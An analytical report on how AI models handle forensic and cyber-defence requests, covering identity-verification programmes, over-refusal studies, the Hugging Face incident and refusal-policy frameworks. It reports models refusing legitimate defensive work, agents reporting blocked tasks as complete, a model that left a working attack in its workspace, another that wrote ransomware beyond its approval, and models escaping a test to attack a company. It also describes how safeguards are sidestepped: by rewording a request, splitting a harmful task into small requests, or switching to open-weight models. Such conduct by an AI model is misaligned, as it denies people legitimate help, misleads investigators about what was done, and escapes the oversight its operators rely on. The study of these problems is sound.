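Forensic suppliers, the companies that sell examination software and services, often work for the police. In an earlier October version of its programme page, Anthropic said that it takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because the risk of somebody passing on or repurposing a model's capabilities is higher in those cases. A later version omits this explanation, so it is unclear whether the policy has changed.

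This caution is justified because software that opens a suspect's phone can also open a journalist's, and an AI company cannot easily see what a supplier's customers do with it. But the caution can produce odd results. An individual who hunts for software flaws to earn rewards can apply for Defense Access with a passport, while a supplier that helps police examine ransomware attacks may face extra doubts because of its customers.

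Verification should have little effect on routine examinations, because log analysis and general questions about artefacts do not require it. A supplier is more likely to need verification to analyse malicious software or to find a way into a locked phone, as in the San Bernardino case. Developing an exploit for such a phone is high-risk work under Anthropic's categories.

Suppliers also face limits on what they can sell. Anthropic's scheme covers only an organisation's own systems by default, and each service or product for customers needs separate approval. A supplier can apply for its own staff to use Claude and give police a finished report. It cannot yet get approval for a product that lets police examiners query a model with reduced safeguards themselves. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak in products for customers, but it refers companies with such plans to a partner programme.

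OpenAI's usage policies require its review and approval for any law-enforcement purpose. Read literally, this covers a detective who asks ChatGPT to interpret a launch record from a suspect's computer. It does not cover a company investigating its own employee or an expert working for the defence. OpenAI also forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in law enforcement without human review, which is sensible for forensic work because models can misinterpret records.

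OpenAI's scheme has a separate government version, but OpenAI limited it in August to defensive cybersecurity that supports an approved government mission. Protecting a police force's network would fit that description better than examining a suspect's laptop. On the *Request Daybreak Access* application form, OpenAI asks whether the applicant is a government body or works on behalf of one.

### The case for and against identity checks

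Identity checks supply information that a request lacks, such as whether a question about the launch record comes from a trainee examiner or an employee under investigation. Anthropic similarly says that legitimate and harmful penetration testing differ in who does the work and under what authority. Checks may also deter misuse, since few people would want to ask for help destroying evidence after identifying themselves.

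The security requirements that accompany the checks are useful in themselves because they make it harder to use stolen access as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did. Anthropic now requires organisations with Defense Access to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier. An intruder still inside the victim's network might steal the replacement key too, but would have to do so again each time the key changed.

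However, verifying a person's identity doesn't show what they will do next. Muneeb Akhter's employer, for example, might have qualified for Defense Access. On Anthropic's Team plans, access applies to every user in the organisation. A check on the company would not have revealed what one of its employees would do minutes after losing his job. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form that its checks will not prevent all misuse.

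The checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions and to anyone under 18, and Anthropic's scheme requires a paid plan. Someone who wants to know what a monitored laptop reveals about them may have the strongest reason not to hand over a photo ID. Applicants who are turned down have little recourse. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it. The company once had to remove some individual users' access because of an error in its own verification process, and made them apply again.

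A broader objection is that two companies now decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview. The first participants OpenAI named in April were mostly large banks, technology companies and security firms. The objection is partly answered by OpenAI's funding of smaller open-source security teams and by both companies' decision to open a tier to individuals. But individuals still cannot normally apply for the most permissive tiers, and an independent expert for the defence may have less access than the prosecution's supplier.

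The case for checking users who ask about artefacts is strongest when an agent would change records on a real system, because authorisation determines whether the change is an exercise or a crime. The case is weakest for explanations, which the companies already give to everyone and which anyone they refused could get from an open-weight model without showing identification.

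## How do models respond in practice, and who is refused?

Company rules allow nearly every question about what an artefact records, but models do not always answer them. Nobody seems to have published a count of false refusals, meaning refusals of legitimate requests, for questions about forensic artefacts. The evidence comes mostly from cyber defence in general, where models have often refused people who were protecting a system or investigating an attack.

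### Students defending a network

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 prompts from a contest in which American student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The contest had authorised all of this work, so every refusal was a mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three models have since been superseded.

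| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Analysis of malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack-related words | 30.5% |
| Without attack-related words | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |

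The zero refusal rate for log analysis is less reassuring for forensics than it looks, because it depends on how Campbell and colleagues sorted the prompts. They put each prompt into the first of eight categories whose keywords it contained, and log analysis came last. A question about logs that also mentioned a breach, malicious software or forensics therefore went into another category. Many questions from investigators would have counted as incident response, where the models refused nearly one in five.

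Attack-related words such as "exploit" and "payload" nearly tripled the refusal rate, but they explain few of the refusals. Given the refusal rates with and without these words, the overall rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of the prompts, or roughly 125, contained them. Those prompts account for about 38 of the 291 refusals, so nearly nine in ten refusals had some other cause.

The subject of the prompt seems to have mattered more than attack-related words or claims of authorisation. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and scored each program by how often it rated a refused prompt as more likely to be refused than an answered one. Guessing would score 50%. A program that used only the attack-related words and claims of authorisation scored 57%, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 83%. This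 is a problem for defenders, who can change a prompt's wording more easily than its subject.

Models refused students more often when they said they had permission. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to refuse such claims because attackers often make them. When the researchers resubmitted the prompts without these claims, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, because a model's responses vary between attempts and the paper does not report retesting the original wording. The study's highest refusal rate was 50%, for prompts with both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation. That figure is even less reliable because, judging by the other rates, it is based on about ten prompts.

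### How reliable are the counts?

A program identified refusals by searching the responses for set phrases. One of these was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malicious software could easily contain, so the refusal rates for such subjects may be too high. Campbell and colleagues also intended to count vague advice as refusal, so the 12.2% of students counted as refused were not all refused outright.

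Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The program had counted 50% of them as refusals and the researchers counted 35%, with agreement on 80%, so the program wrongly flagged 35 responses and missed five refusals. This does not show that the published rates are upper bounds, as Campbell and colleagues conclude. The program flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample must have contained a much higher share of refusals. In the full set, unflagged responses outnumber flagged ones by seven to one, which makes missed refusals matter much more. If 35% of the flagged responses and 5% of the unflagged ones were misclassified there too, the true rate would be about 12.3%, almost the same as the published figure. Five missed refusals are too few for a precise estimate, but the overall rate may well be about right even if the comparisons between subjects are not.

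### Current models

The newest measurement, *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026), tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 430 software flaws. Each model received three requests per flaw: to find and explain it, to write a minimal demonstration that it was real, and to write a working attack. Three security experts rated how far each demonstration would take someone towards a usable attack. The study counted the explanations and the less dangerous demonstrations as safe, which made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

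Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. One reason is that they refused every request for a demonstration, however harmless. GPT-6 Astra refused only five of the 430 requests for explanations, so nearly all its false refusals concerned demonstrations. The published rates imply that Opus 5.5 also refused almost half of the requests for explanations. Those refusals are more worrying for forensics, because asking what an artefact records is more like asking for an explanation than a demonstration.

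Companies' filters, or an automatic switch to another model, accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. This doesn't show that the models would have helped without the filters, because a model can't refuse a request that a filter has already blocked. Training a model to be more helpful would therefore do little for defenders unless the company also adjusted its filters. Anthropic accepts more false refusals in exchange for the wide safety margin it chose for Fable 5.

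A refusal rate alone is a poor measure of a model's judgement. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biology prompts, makes this point by also measuring how well each model separates risky requests from harmless ones. Saebo and colleagues use a similar measure, adding the share of safe requests that a model accepts to the share of risky ones that it refuses, then subtracting one. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero, and a perfect model scores one. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.72 and Opus 5.5 only 0.38, although both refused every risky request.

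Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the less dangerous demonstrations but only 75.8% of the more dangerous ones. Its refusals came after an average of about 247,000 tokens of work, and in eight cases it had already left a working demonstration or attack in its workspace. Refusing this late can waste an investigator's time without keeping the result from an attacker.

Pairs of expert ratings fell on opposite sides of the line between safe and risky 18% of the time, so some of the false refusals are open to argument. The benchmark contains no forensic work. The nearest evidence comes from *SecRespond*, the test on compromised servers described earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to work on one of the ten.

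### What investigators have run into

*ChatGPT*, an early 2023 article by Henseler of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, quotes the chatbot declining to process a conversation because it contained "profanity and offensive language". Henseler called this a handicap for a tool meant to help analyse conversations between criminals.

Refusals were not a consistent obstacle. In June 2023, Henseler and van Beek, in *ChatGPT as a Copilot for Investigating Digital Evidence*, gave GPT-4 twelve chats from a fictitious drug case, some containing threats. GPT-4 summarised them all and suggested who might be leading the group and who was arranging transport. But Henseler and van Beek warned that training a model to be harmless can limit its use on criminals' conversations. The chats were also written for a training course and may be milder than those on a real suspect's phone.

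The best-documented refusal of a forensic request came in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its investigators wanted models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, which the company does not name, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The investigators then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

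Log analysis was the only category in which the student defenders had met no refusals. The difference is probably that a student can ask how to search a log without pasting in an attack, while an investigator who wants a log interpreted has to supply it, including whatever the attacker typed.

This log was also hard to interpret. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident, wrote on the website of SANS, a training organisation, that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. The models had scattered test code that investigators could not distinguish from real malicious software, so Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The investigators had lost access to the commercial models for work that depended heavily on careful interpretation.

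Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that during an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads", and worried about providers flagging an investigator's account. Cisco Talos, a security research group, wrote that each refusal forces an analyst back to manual work, and that changing models delayed Hugging Face's response to the incident. Lee advised testing an open-weight model in advance, because applying for an exception takes time that investigators may not have. DeGrazia argued in *When Frontier Models Say No* that commercial providers design their restrictions for average users, not for analysts with huge amounts of data.

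All four were commenting on a single incident, so their agreement does not show that such refusals are common. Some also have an interest in the matter, since Hugging Face hosts open models and DeGrazia teaches a course on running models locally. Hugging Face gave no figure for the delay and said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures". However, TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reported in September that refusals were pushing security companies to use several models and host open-weight ones themselves, which suggests a wider effect.

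Refusals may do more damage as investigators delegate work to agents. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused request or do the job by hand, while an agent may report the task as complete even though it failed. If a forensic agent skipped a log because a filter had blocked it, and its report did not mention this, the investigator might conclude that the log contained nothing of interest.

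### One request with two openings

Linder and colleagues found a different kind of inconsistency when they gave three leading models two versions of the request described earlier, to copy password files and delete the log. The versions asked for identical actions and differed only in their opening words, yet all three models refused one and complied with the other. One request cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that the models were basing their decisions on something other than the harm their actions would do.

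Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by five properties of its technical content, ignoring the user's stated purpose. The table gives their experts' ratings for the request above. As an illustration, the last column applies the same definitions to a simple question about what a log records.

| Property | What it measures | Copy password files and delete the log | What does this log record? |
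|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful | None or minimal |
| Offensive risk | Likely harm if the user means harm | Moderate | Negligible |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | Low to moderate | Low |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited | Moderate |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask | Low | High |

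A company would then choose which combinations to allow. The strictest sample policy that Linder and colleagues describe allows only requests with low risk and at least a moderate defensive benefit. This policy would refuse the first request and allow the second. But someone could argue that explaining a log has a negligible defensive benefit because it does not make any system safer. The same policy would then refuse a textbook question, so the outcome depends heavily on who rates the request.

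The experts identified the five properties by looking for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment. In one pair, a user asks how to make a program start automatically on a Windows computer or on a particular network device. MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques puts both in the same category, but Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as less risky and more common among honest users. A ban on a whole category, such as anti-forensics, could not account for differences like this.

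The properties also have gaps. Linder and colleagues say that frequency ratings are highly subjective because experts judge by the places where they have worked, and they recommend using real data instead. A rating for altered timestamps would depend on which group the expert had in mind, because examiners ask about them far more often than the general public does. The properties do not separate explaining an action from carrying it out, though the paper suggests adding this distinction. It would be valuable for artefacts, because an agent that deletes a log does much more for its user than one that only explains how.

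### What a refusal rule stops, and whom it costs

False refusals can fall mostly on one group of honest askers, though the earlier example with narrow and wide safety margins treated them all alike. In a second invented example, 10,000 people ask about a record that shows whether a program ran, and 50 of them want to hide something. Under the rule, the model refuses half of the questions that mention tampering and 2% of the rest.

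| Who asks | People | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| People with something to hide who mention tampering | 40 | 20 |
| People with something to hide who do not mention it | 10 | 0 |
| Investigators and trainees who mention tampering | 1,000 | 500 |
| Everyone else with a harmless question | 8,950 | 179 |

The rule stops 20 of the 50 people with something to hide and refuses 679 people with harmless questions, or about 34 for each person it stops. Investigators and trainees who ask about tampering make up a tenth of the people with harmless questions but receive nearly three-quarters of the false refusals. Fewer than 3% of the people refused have something to hide, so a refusal is very weak evidence that a person does.

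Better accuracy would help, but for half of the refusals to fall on people with something to hide, the rule could refuse only 20 of the other 9,950 people, or about one in 500. The models in the student contest refused about one in eight.

Some of the 20 people stopped would get the answer from a manual or an open-weight model. If half of them did, the rule would keep the answer from only ten people, with 68 false refusals for each of them.

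Refusal is easier to justify when honest people seldom make the request. Suppose 100 people ask an agent to copy password files and delete the log, and half of them are malicious. Refusing everyone stops 50 malicious people and inconveniences 50 honest ones, and the harm prevented is much greater than the inconvenience. The frequency property is in effect an estimate of the share of requesters who are malicious. Linder and colleagues caution that rarity alone is weak evidence of malice, because some legitimate administrative tasks are also rare.

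### Intent, content, identity or pattern

A refusal rule can be based on the user's stated intent, the content of the request, who the user is, or the pattern of all their requests.

People can easily lie about their intentions, so a claim of good intentions should not count for much. Models treat such claims inconsistently. On a sample of 50 tasks, Saebo and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 accepted 53.4% of safe requests when users gave no reason, but only 37.0% when they claimed to be students with a lab assignment. Stated roles had the opposite effect on GPT-5.6 Terra, an older model, which refused 54.5% of risky requests without a stated role and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one, depending on the role. The responses of three other models hardly changed.

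An admission of bad intentions is much better evidence, because people with honest reasons have no cause to make one. Muneeb Akhter's first question about logs mentioned deleting databases, which should at least make a model cautious. But a rule that relies on admissions misses anyone careful enough not to make one.

Judging requests by their content avoids the problem of users lying, and works well for general explanations, which do little harm whoever reads them. It works less well for actions such as clearing a log, which can be routine or criminal. It can also fail for investigators, as Hugging Face found. A filter that looks for attack commands will find them in the evidence an investigator pastes in, even though the investigator wants them explained, not run. To avoid this, the filter would have to assess what the user wants the model to produce as well as the pasted text.

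CTech, an Israeli technology news site, observed after the Hugging Face incident that the difference between defence and attack often lies in who issues a command, which system they control and what authority they have. Verifying a user's identity establishes only who is issuing the command.

Checks can also be weak in practice. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security practitioner Helton (2026) described how Claude Code blocked a question about new settings in a common programming tool. Anthropic approved Helton for wider access within days. Helton reports that the model then wrote ransomware, which the approval did not cover. This suggests that verification reduced false refusals for this user, but that the remaining limits failed. The account covers one person's experience in April 2026, before Anthropic replaced the scheme with its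 three tiers.

Misuse may be visible only across a whole conversation. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that people can defeat their method by splitting a harmful task into requests that each contribute little. They cite the GTG-1002 espionage operation as an example, and say that companies also need safeguards that assess multiple requests together. Questions about artefacts are easy to split in this way. Somebody who wanted to hide their use of a program could ask what one kind of record contains, then another, and each question would be one that a trainee might ask.

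A malicious user's whole conversation might look like a trainee's, since a forensics course also covers one kind of record after another. An investigator's history would look more suspicious, because it would contain long discussions of attacks and a lot of malicious code. Patterns are therefore a better reason for a person to review an account than for a filter to refuse the next question. It would be a clearer warning sign if a user went from asking what records mean to asking for changes on a particular machine, but the user can hide this by starting again with another account or another company's model.

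Agents have one more source of information, the system they are working on. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, argue that agents cannot reliably verify a user's authorisation and should examine their surroundings before deciding whether to refuse. The eight models they tested, from late 2025 and early 2026, seldom did so. The models' refusals depended more on how a target looked on the surface than on what it really was, and in the most informative set of tests, agents checked first and then correctly refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

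Such a check might work better in forensics than in many other fields, because an examiner's agent normally works on a copy of a disk, while somebody hiding traces has to change the machine itself. An agent that could tell a copy from a live system could analyse the copy freely and ask for evidence of permission before altering the live system. It would still have trouble telling an administrator from a dishonest employee if both had access to the same server.
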